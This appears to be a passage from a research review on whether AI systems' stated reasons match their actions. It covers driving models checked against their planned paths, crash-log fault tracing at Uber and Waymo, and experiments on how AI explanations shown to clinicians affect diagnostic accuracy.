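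To test whether such training helps with rare dangers, Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model planned a suitable path in 31.8% of the scenes, compared with 15.4% for Alpamayo 1.5. The stated reason and the path were both correct responses to the same cause in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is only about five scenes against three, though the team describes it as a 1.6-fold improvement.

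They also say that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can write a consistent reason and still compute its path some other way. By their definition, changing a faithful model's written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" must make it turn right. They considered it impractical to train for this directly. They tested the finished model for consistency and for its response to hazards, but did not edit its decisions to see whether the path changed.

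Training a model to match its reasons to its path may also make the reasons less true. Chembu and colleagues compared each of four driving models with a general-purpose model built on the same or a closely related language model. All four driving models scored lower on causal questions, by 2 to 34 percentage points, and Alpamayo 1.5 had the largest drop. Drops were largest where the reward linked the reasoning to the recorded path, and smallest where it graded answers separately. Four pairs are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern suggests that developers should keep testing whether the reasons are true during this training.

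### Making the reason a cause by design

Jain and colleagues keep the reasons outside the planner, so they don't need to determine what goes on inside the model. A vision-language model records facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line and the free distance ahead. A separate planner proposes 32 paths, and a fixed rule removes any that conflict with those facts, such as a path that crosses the stop line at a red light. Whenever the rule changes the car's path, an auditor can look up which fact was responsible.

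The sheet does not explain why the planner preferred one of the remaining paths, and the stated facts are sometimes wrong. On real images, the model missed about a third of red lights. In a test set of difficult scenes, the rule changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated fact in 40% of them. The driving score rose from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. But a control that changed the path in the same frames without using any facts also produced some of that gain, and the rule's 2.0-point advantage over the control could be due to chance.

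When the researchers filled in the sheet with exact facts from maps and human annotations, the advantage over a matching control rose to 3.6 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. They also gave the model's facts to a learned component that ranks the paths. Removing the facts changed the component's choice in more than a third of frames, so it was using them, but they did not improve its driving. Nobody could tell which fact had led to which of its choices.

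## Tracing faults in driving systems with explanations and logs

When a car makes a bad manoeuvre, its stated reason can at most suggest where engineers might look for the fault, because that reason may not have determined the path. Engineers also have the car's logs, which record many times a second what the sensors detected and what the software computed from it. They can replay a log through the software, change one thing and see whether it still produces the same manoeuvre.

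### From a bad manoeuvre to a repair

Most tools for tracing faults assume a modular driving system, in which separate programs pass messages along a chain. Perception identifies the objects around the car, localisation works out where the car is, planning chooses a short path, and control turns that path into steering and braking. If such a car brakes hard on an empty road, an engineer could trace the cause as follows.

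1. Replay the log and look for the first wrong message. Perhaps perception reported a stationary vehicle where the video shows only a shadow.
2. Simplify the scenario by removing other road users and irrelevant seconds, checking each time that the car still brakes.
3. Delete the false vehicle from perception's output and rerun planning and control. If the car no longer brakes, that message caused the braking.
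4. Repair perception, for example by retraining it on more shadows.
5. Rerun the original scenario, then others in which the car ought to brake, in case the repaired software now overlooks dark vehicles.

Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* why each step is harder than it sounds. The modules run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, and each output affects what the sensors pick up next. A small error in perception may show up only later, in planning. Simulators do not always give the same result twice. Even removing a car from the scenario can cause problems, because that car may have been holding up another, which now reaches the test car at a different time.

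Different faults can also produce the same manoeuvre. A car that fails to stop may have missed the obstacle, or detected it but failed to brake. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on Waymo's July 2026 recall, describes cars that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Developers would fix the first fault by changing the software's priorities and the second by improving recognition.

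### Which steps have tools

Shaw and colleagues searched for research on debugging, rather than testing, self-driving software published between January 2015 and February 2025. They found only 15 papers. Two analyse past bugs and repairs, and the other 13 present or try out methods. The table gives examples for each task.

| Task | What the tool does | Where its makers tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Saves the software's internal state at the failure, so that an engineer can reload it and step through the code | Real-world or industrial setting |
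| Simplify | ACAV cuts a long accident recording down to the critical seconds | Laboratory |
| Find the faulty module or message | DVCA replays a violation in simulation with altered module outputs | Real-world or industrial setting |
| Find the faulty module or message | ROCAS alters both the traffic scene and the software's internal state | Laboratory |
| Explain | ACAV links the events that led to the accident; another method computes Shapley values for a lane-change model | Laboratory |
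| Repair | ARIEL searches for a better order of priority among rules such as lane keeping and pedestrian avoidance | Laboratory |

Every task therefore has at least one tool, but none automatically traces a failure to the faulty lines of code. Repairs are also rarely small. One of the two bug studies found that they changed 104 lines on average.

It is much less clear whether the tools help engineers. Shaw and colleagues put six papers in the "real-world or industrial" group, but a paper can qualify by using recordings of real drives, even if no engineer tried the tool. They found no reports of practical experience and little industry involvement. They also cite an older study of ordinary software in which tools that ranked suspicious code did not always speed up repairs.

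The review leaves out end-to-end systems such as vision-language-action models. These have no separate perception module whose messages an engineer could check, so finding the faulty component requires analysing a neural network.

### The log of the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with a safety operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, asked Uber to play back the recorded data and built a timeline from it. The entries below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

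| Seconds before impact | Software classified the woman as | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
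| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate her movement and treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane for longer, it predicted that she would stay in that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

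A separate rule then delayed the braking. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so in an emergency the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible by then.

By a rough calculation, the wrong predictions left the car too little room to stop. At the logged speeds, it was about 47 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits. At 1.2 seconds before the crash, it had only about 22 metres left.

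If the software had written a reason for its path 2.5 seconds before impact, a faithful one would have been "Keep speed because the cyclist is staying in the next lane". An engineer who read that might have looked for a fault in how the software predicts cyclists' paths. But the log has a pattern, visible only across several entries, in which the prediction went back to "stationary" when the classification changed. That points to the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions. Investigators also needed Uber's account of the design, since the log recorded what the software did but not why Uber had programmed it that way.

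The sentence would also have left out the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving. It would not have mentioned that the operator looked down towards the centre console from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no input from her around that time, and streaming records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the drive. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her distraction by her phone, and that the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators.

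Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed braking. When the company reran the crash in simulation, the new software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to prevent the crash. Because Uber had made several changes at once, the rerun cannot show which were necessary. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the braking delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

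Volvo came closer to changing a single factor when it simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while children were boarding. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for a fault that looked the same to a bystander. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again before it had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. All the recalled cars had the new software by the time of the report, so anyone who saw only the January incident might conclude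 that the repair had failed.

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an exchange that nobody on the street could have seen. The car stopped and sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on. No crash followed, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

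Engineers could test how much the answer mattered by rerunning the recording, once with the answer "Yes" and once with no answer. If the car waits in both cases, the wrong answer made the difference, and Waymo would need to look at what the agent saw on the screen. The company would still have to ask why the software needed help to recognise flashing lights, and whether one wrong answer should be enough to send the car past them.

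### Checking the path against the stated reason

Engineers working on a vision-language-action model have no such chain of messages, but they have the sentence in which the model describes its next manoeuvre. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) treat this sentence as a specification of what the car should do and compare it with the planned path. The comparison can be useful even if the sentence did not determine the path. For example, if the model writes "turn left" but plans a path to the right, an engineer can investigate the mismatch.

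The researchers ran Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives and collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths, called DriveAlignBench. They chose the pairs for variety, so the rates do not describe ordinary driving. Annotators first judged each reason without looking at the path, and accepted it if it was true to the scene, safe to carry out and logical.

They rejected 50 of the 150 reasons, 43 of them at least partly for misdescribing the scene. One was an instruction to keep a distance from a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Reasons for routine driving were the most reliable, with 61 of 75 acceptable for lane keeping but only 16 of 42 for lane changes.

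The annotators then checked whether the paths matched the 100 reliable reasons and, separately, whether the paths were safe.

| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path does not match the reason | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Path matches the reason | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

An alarm that detected every mismatch and nothing else would catch 7 of the 9 unsafe paths (78%). It would go off 26 times, and 7 of those alarms (27%) would be for unsafe paths. The link is unlikely to be due to chance, because if mismatches were unrelated to danger, an overlap this large would occur in about one in a thousand such samples.

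The 78% applies only to the reliable reasons. The full set of 150 contains 17 unsafe paths, 8 of which came with reasons that the annotators had rejected. In those 8 cases, a match between the path and the reason is little evidence that the path is safe, because a path can follow a bad reason. A car would need to screen out bad reasons before using the alarm, and in this study people did the screening.

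### An automatic checker

Yu and colleagues also automated the comparison. A judge, usually a language model, rates the agreement between the reason and the path from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. Judges given only the path's coordinates often misclassified a bend in the road as a manoeuvre. The same problem may also have affected Manalu and colleagues' left-or-right comparison. In one scene, Alpamayo's output gave the planned manoeuvre as a nudge left around a bin. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, but only because the road curved right. Within its lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

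The researchers therefore added the path's distance from the lane centre, taken from a detailed map. With this addition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used as the judge, wrongly flagged 4 matching paths instead of 15 and found 21 of the 26 real mismatches instead of 18. The next table shows how well various alarms detected unsafe paths. The ranges cover different judges or versions.

| Alarm | Unsafe paths flagged, of 9 | Safe paths flagged, of 91 |
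|---|---|---|
| Mismatches identified by people | 7 | 19 |
| Checker with lane position | 7 | 18–38 |
| Checker without lane position | 5–6 | 28–44 |
| Fixed rules that match phrases to movements | 2 | 20 |
| Another road user within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 |
| Unusual camera images | 0–3 | 3–16 |

The best checker did about as well as the human labels. However, nine unsafe paths is a very small sample, and the last two alarms, which ignore the text, are simple. The team also collected 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, all with reliable reasons. Ten of these paths did not match their reasons, and the checkers flagged 7 to 10 of the 15. Lane position had no clear benefit.

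Using the checker to brake a moving car would be difficult, partly because Alpamayo produces a new plan ten times a second. The only judge that came close to that speed with lane position also raised the most false alarms, 38. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised 21 but took nearly four seconds per plan. With one judge, Qwen3.5-4B, sounding the alarm only after two flags in a row raised the share of flagged paths that were real mismatches from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

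Speed and false alarms matter less to an engineer sorting recorded drives. The best checker flagged 25 of the 100 plans, and seven of those were unsafe. A random 25 would contain about two unsafe plans. The study did not test this use with engineers, and one annotator labelled most of the pairs alone.

### When fog or noise changes the reason

Developers can also use a stated reason as a warning without comparing it with the planned path. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested whether a change in the reason shows that poor camera images have affected the plan. The two Nvidia researchers ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenarios, first with clean images and then with eight disturbances: darkness, glare, light fog, heavy fog and four strengths of random noise. The reason changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. In those cases the path moved 21.82 metres on average, compared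 with 4.13 metres when the reason stayed the same.

These distances are easy to misread. Each path has 64 points, and the measure combines the movement of all of them:

$$\lVert T-T'\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{64} d_k^2}$$

where $d_k$ is the distance between point $k$ on the clean path $T$ and on the disturbed path $T'$. If every point moved by the same distance, the result would be eight times that distance. The averages therefore correspond to shifts of about 2.7 metres and 0.5 metres per point. The ratio between them is still more than five to one.

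The researchers then treated any change in the reason as an alarm and any path movement above 5 metres (about 0.6 metres per point) as unsafe. The alarm was right 83% of the time and caught 65% of the unsafe movements. It worked best under the weakest noise, where it caught 79% of them and went off in 4% of the other cases. Under the strongest noise, it caught 63% and went off in 27% of the other cases.

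A path can move without getting worse. The average error, measured against the path the car actually took, was 2.00 metres with clean images and rose by only 0.01 to 0.30 metres under the disturbances. Darkness changed 39% of the reasons but added 0.05 metres to the error. The alarm therefore shows that the disturbance has affected the model's output, but an engineer still has to judge whether the new path is dangerous.

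The link between the text and the path does not show that the reasons are faithful, because fog that hides the car ahead can change both without one affecting the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link a correlation.

Part of the gap could come from the test's random numbers, which Alpamayo uses both to choose its words and to start planning its path. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, but they do not report keeping separate random numbers for the two stages. If both stages draw on one sequence, a longer or shorter sentence would change the path's starting point, and that alone could move the path. Repeating the test with a fixed starting point for the path would show whether this contributes to the gap.

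A car on the road has no clean copy of a foggy image to compare it with. The researchers suggest comparing the reasons from successive moments instead, but a reason should also change when the traffic changes. Developers can already use the original method on recorded drives by adding noise to each clip and inspecting those where the reason changes. They would still miss about a third of the large changes in the car's path, because in those cases the model wrote exactly the same sentence.

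## Choosing what to show clinicians

A clinician usually sees an AI's output once, while the patient waits, whereas an engineer can replay a car's log as often as necessary. The designer of a clinical system therefore has to choose what to show. The simplest display is the prediction with the system's confidence in it. Any addition takes time to read, so the designer should have evidence that it improves decisions.

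### Whether to add an explanation

Explanations of AI advice improved health professionals' performance in five of the 13 studies that measured their effect, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. These results come from *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. The count ignores the size of the effects, and the review treats as an explanation anything that a study's authors intended to clarify the AI's advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical work.

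Results vary partly because an explanation can make clinicians more willing to follow the AI's advice, whether right or wrong. In two of the studies, clinicians accepted more correct advice when it came with an explanation. In three, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong, because clinicians accepted more of its errors.

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and clinicians reject its advice in 20 of those 80 and in 10 of the other 20. If an explanation halves both kinds of rejection, clinicians gain up to 10 correct decisions and lose up to 5. Their accuracy rises even though they have become no better at telling good advice from bad. With a less accurate AI, the same explanation could lower their accuracy.

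There is less evidence on showing clinicians the AI's confidence, and Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of it. In one, showing it improved diagnosis, but clinicians did worse when the system reported high confidence, perhaps because they checked less. A system should be correct about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence, and its developer needs to confirm this on patients like those it will be used for.

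Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, added information to a display one layer at a time. Twenty-eight clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour. They judged ten images alone and then ten with each of four displays:

1. the AI's label
2. the label and a probability for each class
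3. the label, the probabilities and the estimated location of the tumour
4. the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked in the location

The clinicians were more accurate with any of the displays than without one. With the label alone, they were right about 74% of the time. Adding probabilities made no measurable difference, but with either display that included a location, they were about 7 percentage points less accurate than with the label alone. They took about 50% longer with the fourth display than with the label alone, and rated it harder to understand.

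Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so tiredness or harder images later on could have caused the drop. The location may also have been little help with this task. It can help a radiologist decide whether a lung scan shows a nodule, but an outline around a breast tumour does not show whether it is malignant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against marking findings on scans, but a good reason not to assume that more information helps.

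Clinicians' opinions are also not enough to decide what to show them. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations to a risk prediction did not significantly change clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a richer display with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. The display showed the patient's risk over time, the factors that contributed most to it and a written recommendation. The clinicians reported less mental workload and more confidence, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as at baseline. A lower workload is useful on a busy ward, but more confidence without more accuracy is a risk because a confident doctor may order fewer checks.

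### Three forms of advice for 101 radiologists

The form of an explanation can matter a good deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All of them typed in diagnoses for the same 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The other three got advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. One of these groups saw a short diagnosis, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

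One patient was a 59-year-old woman whose melanoma had spread from a blind eye through her body. The short version suggested a cancer that had probably started in the eye, possibly as a melanoma. The step-by-step version went through her symptoms, scans and history and ended with a diagnosis of melanoma. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma.

| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
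|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Short diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% for the first entry, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did clearly better than the radiologists without AI. It also beat the short diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). The list averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanation 189, so length does not explain the lead over the list.

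The list did the most harm when its first entry was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. The correct diagnosis was first in 13 cases, second in three, and missing in the other four. The last three entries were never correct, so they only gave the radiologists more to read.

This gives designers reason to be careful about showing alternatives. Fok and Weld argued that people need to compare a recommendation with the other options, but they meant explanations that let the user check each option. A brief reason for each of five diagnoses evidently did not let users do that.

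### How well the radiology result holds up

The step-by-step group also received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasons and in 15 when it gave a short diagnosis. The extra correct case could add up to 5 points if the radiologists would otherwise have missed it, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point lead.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with the short version. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy on those cases was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the short diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasons.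 This check is not decisive either, because these were probably the easier cases, which left little room for one format to do better than another.

A third analysis accounted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills. In that analysis, the lead over the short diagnosis was not statistically significant (P = 0.081), but the article prints the same figures for a second comparison, so one of the two may be a misprint.

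Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists to recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures do not support this when step-by-step reasons are compared with a short diagnosis, because both groups followed wrong advice equally often. The groups differed when GPT-4's diagnosis was correct. When the diagnosis was correct but the explanation was faulty, 94.0% of the answers in the step-by-step group matched the diagnosis, compared with 81.2% in the short-diagnosis group. If the radiologists had been checking the steps, they should have agreed less often when the steps were faulty. Instead they agreed slightly more often than when the explanation was sound (90.8%).

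The contrast between 80.0% and 30.4% also needs care because the groups saw different mistakes. The step-by-step version was wrong in four cases, and the first entry on the list was wrong in seven. Some errors are easier to accept than others. For example, "metastatic carcinoma" is close to the correct diagnosis for a melanoma that has spread. The researchers also counted any answer that matched GPT-4's as following it, including answers that a radiologist would have reached alone. Even so, the gap is large enough that a ranked list is a risky choice for a model that is often wrong.

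The "short diagnosis" averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, so the experiment compares long explanations with short ones more than it compares an explanation with no explanation.

The biggest obstacle to applying the result today is that the experiment, run in late 2025, used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, which is far weaker than current models. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so a list would mislead less often, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for a radiologist to notice. GPT-4 alone was already more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those that saw its output in any of the three formats.

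### Explaining this patient, in clinical terms

Earlier experiments compared explanations of a single case with explanations of how a model works in general. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. The radiologists were more accurate and more open to the advice when the explanation pointed to features of the image in front of them than when it relied on prototypes, which are typical examples. According to the paper, they were mostly unaware of this influence.

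Jackson and colleagues' review, which may include the same experiment, also supports explaining the individual case. In one study, these explanations improved performance more than general information about the model did, and in another they increased agreement with the AI. Two further studies compared different explanations of this kind and found no difference in performance. Designers can therefore be fairly comfortable choosing to explain the individual patient's case, but they have little evidence for preferring one method of doing so to another.

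Designers often choose between two ways to explain a prediction from a patient's record: a SHAP plot, which uses bars to show how much each factor contributed, or a sentence in clinical language. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients awaiting surgery, before and after seeing an AI's advice. They accepted more of the advice when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with a SHAP plot.

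A surgeon has to work out what a bar labelled "haemoglobin +0.8" means, whereas "her haemoglobin is low and this operation often causes heavy bleeding" gives a familiar reason. But the study compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, and accepting advice is good only when the advice is good. The sentence may also be less faithful to the model than the bar. If the model never used the type of operation, the second half of the sentence gives a reason that a doctor would have but that did not affect the prediction. A designer can reduce this risk by mentioning only factors that the attribution method found and by letting the surgeon open the underlying numbers.

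Some clinicians like SHAP plots once someone has explained them. The cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked the quick overview from the bars and colours, though several at first found the axes and units unclear. They asked for normal ranges beside the values and a better view of changes over time. One clinician was pleased that the top factor "matches what I would have guessed". That match makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the model relied on that factor.

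Small preference studies cannot determine which explanations other hospitals should use either. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians evaluated three ways of explaining predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. The researchers warn against generalising their findings broadly to all specialties or clinical settings. A hospital could poll its own staff, but that would show only which explanation they preferred, not whether it improved their decisions.

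### How much detail

The right amount of detail probably depends on how long people spend with each case. Kraft and colleagues tested explanations with eight professionals who score sleep recordings, a task that takes far longer than answering an alert. Six preferred a medium level of detail, two wanted the most detailed version and none chose the brief one. Staff in intensive care have much less time. Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and nurses there, and seven asked for simple, concise, optional explanations.

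Clinicians' experience also matters, but the evidence doesn't support a simple rule. Kraft and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations, while experts gained no significant benefit. This suggests giving junior staff more detail, but one study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that explanations helped only experts when the AI was uncertain. A junior doctor may not know enough to notice that a reason in an explanation is wrong.

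Zhu and colleagues saw senior clinicians open more of the data and use it to challenge the AI's reasoning, while junior clinicians explored less and used the same display to organise their own analysis. This favours a short explanation that anyone can expand, rather than a separate version for each grade of staff. Experts could also skip the details on routine cases. However, these studies did not compare expandable explanations with fixed ones, so the evidence for this design comes from how clinicians behaved and what they asked for.

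### Before or after the clinician's own reading

Kraft and colleagues' sleep study also tested when to show the AI's output. The eight scorers marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in brain-wave recordings. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose sleep disorders. In half the conditions, the scorers had the AI's suggestions from the start. In the other half, they first marked the recording without the AI, then reviewed it again using the suggestions as a check.

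At each stage, they worked on one recording with the AI's suggestions alone and on another with suggestions and explanations. The explanations showed the AI's confidence over time, the threshold at which it suggested an arousal, and which signals had most influenced its suggestions.

The main measure was F1, which combines the share of marked arousals that are real with the share of real arousals that the scorer marked. A perfect score is 1. Because the AI did better on some recordings than others, Kraft and colleagues divided the scorers' result by the AI's own:

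$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{F1_{\text{scorer with AI}}}{F1_{\text{AI alone}}}$$

| When the AI's output appeared | What it included | F1, AI alone | F1, scorer with AI | $\mathcal{R}$ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the scorer's own reading | Suggestions only | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 38 min |
| After the scorer's own reading | Suggestions and explanations | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 66 min |
| From the start | Suggestions only | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 18 min |
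| From the start | Suggestions and explanations | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 36 min |

The study's main result is that explanations improved performance by about 30% when the AI served as a check, based on a rise in $\mathcal{R}$ from 0.69 to 0.90. About half of that rise comes from the AI doing worse on the recording with explanations, which made the divisor smaller. The scorers' own F1 rose by about 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. Differences between the recordings could explain even this increase, because each condition used a different one. When the AI's output was available from the start, explanations made no significant difference to $\mathcal{R}$, and the scorers' own F1 was lower with them.

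The results depend even more on which marks count as correct. These scores compare the scorers' marks with those of hospital experts, and the AI had learned from marks of the same kind. A higher score may therefore mean that the scorers began to mark more like the AI. Kraft and colleagues also built a second standard from the unaided marks of all eight scorers and the hospital expert. By that standard, the scorers averaged 0.57 both alone and after checking with the AI. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, so it is hard to say what would count as an improvement.

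The results on timing are a little clearer. Scorers tended to count too few arousals, and the shortfall was about 24 percentage points smaller when they used the AI as a check than when they had it from the start. But checking took roughly twice as long, the recordings again differed, and six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI from the start. One of those six finished a recording in five minutes by looking only at the places the AI had suggested, and so would not have noticed anything it had missed.

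Explanations also nearly doubled the median time at both stages. Part of the increase came from the instructions, which required scorers to engage with the explanations, and the scorers got faster with practice. One scorer believed that explanations had made the work much faster, but took about twice as long with them at the checking stage. Designers should measure reading time instead of asking users about it.

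Results from eight scorers are not enough for a hospital to conclude that AI advice should always come after the clinician's own judgment. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which suggestions helped doctors more before they had formed a first idea than afterwards. The best order may depend on whether the clinician is more likely to overlook something or to be misled by the advice.

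### What clinicians ask for, and how that may change

Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive care staff about what they would want from an alert that predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will get worse. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate or blood pressure, rather than routine facts such as length of stay. A long stay raises a patient's risk, but a nurse can't do anything about it at the bedside. Nine wanted the patient's history and other context, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased.

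The interviewees expected to need explanations most when a tool was new. Eleven said their trust would come to depend on repeated use, accurate predictions and what happened to patients afterwards. This is a sounder basis for trust than one convincing explanation, but it works only if staff find out how patients fared, including those whose alerts they dismissed. A system could help by showing how many of its recent alerts on the ward were correct.

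The claim that explanations become less important over time is still a prediction. Eleven of the interviewees had used decision support software, but it was not driven by AI, and the other three had never used computer-based decision support. To test the claim, a hospital would have to record how often staff open the explanations over several months, and whether those who stop opening them still notice wrong alerts.

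The interviewees tolerated disagreement between explanation methods because either explanation would have led them to examine the patient. In one example, only one of the two methods listed the vital sign that had set off the alarm. Three interviewees, however, warned that factors that seemed out of place could confuse them.

Clinicians' tolerance of conflicting explanations is reasonable if the alert only prompts them to check the patient. It would be dangerous if they chose a treatment from the explanation, because one list might point to the lungs and the other to the heart. Rahman and colleagues used only correct predictions, so the interviews cannot show how staff would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm. The conflict might even be a useful warning then.

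When explanation methods disagree, showing a busy nurse both explanations is a poor way to handle it. Developers have time to compare the methods before release and find out why they differ. They can then choose the method that answers the clinician's question, and leave the explanation out where the methods disagree about something that would change treatment.

### What to build, and how sure to be

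The evidence best supports starting with a simple display and testing every addition, because explanations failed to improve performance in most of the experiments that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. The tests should include cases where the AI's advice is wrong. If every prediction is correct, the display that makes clinicians agree with the AI most often will score best.

For a sepsis alert, a reasonable first version would show the predicted risk, the share of recent alerts that proved correct, and trends in two or three vital signs or lab results that strongly influenced the prediction, with their normal ranges. Further detail would be one click away. Clinicians have asked for most of these features, but none of these studies tested the combination on patients. The hospital would need to compare this version with an alert that shows only the risk.

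Designers have moderate evidence against showing clinicians a ranked list of five diagnoses from a language model, and weaker evidence that step-by-step reasons are better than a short answer. Both findings come from one experiment with an outdated model. A hospital could repeat it at modest cost with its current model, giving every group the same cases and the same correct and incorrect diagnoses so that only the explanations differ.

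The evidence on timing is the weakest. Where missed findings are the main concern and staff have the time, a hospital could try the AI as a second check. The hospital should count the findings that staff add and remove at that stage, and have someone who has not seen the AI's output judge which changes were right.

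## Preventing explanations from persuading people of wrong answers

Explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones, but researchers have studied clinicians' trust far more than this harm. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 33 studies that measured how explanations affect trust, 24 of them with a positive result, but only six that measured safety. Of those six, two found a benefit, two found harm, and two found mixed results or no effect.

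### How a reason changes what people see

Suppose someone photographs a harmless but slightly uneven mole, and an app reports melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If the app gives no reason, the person has to look at the mole and judge. If it adds that the mole's two halves differ in shape, the person will compare them and probably find a difference, because few moles are perfectly symmetrical.

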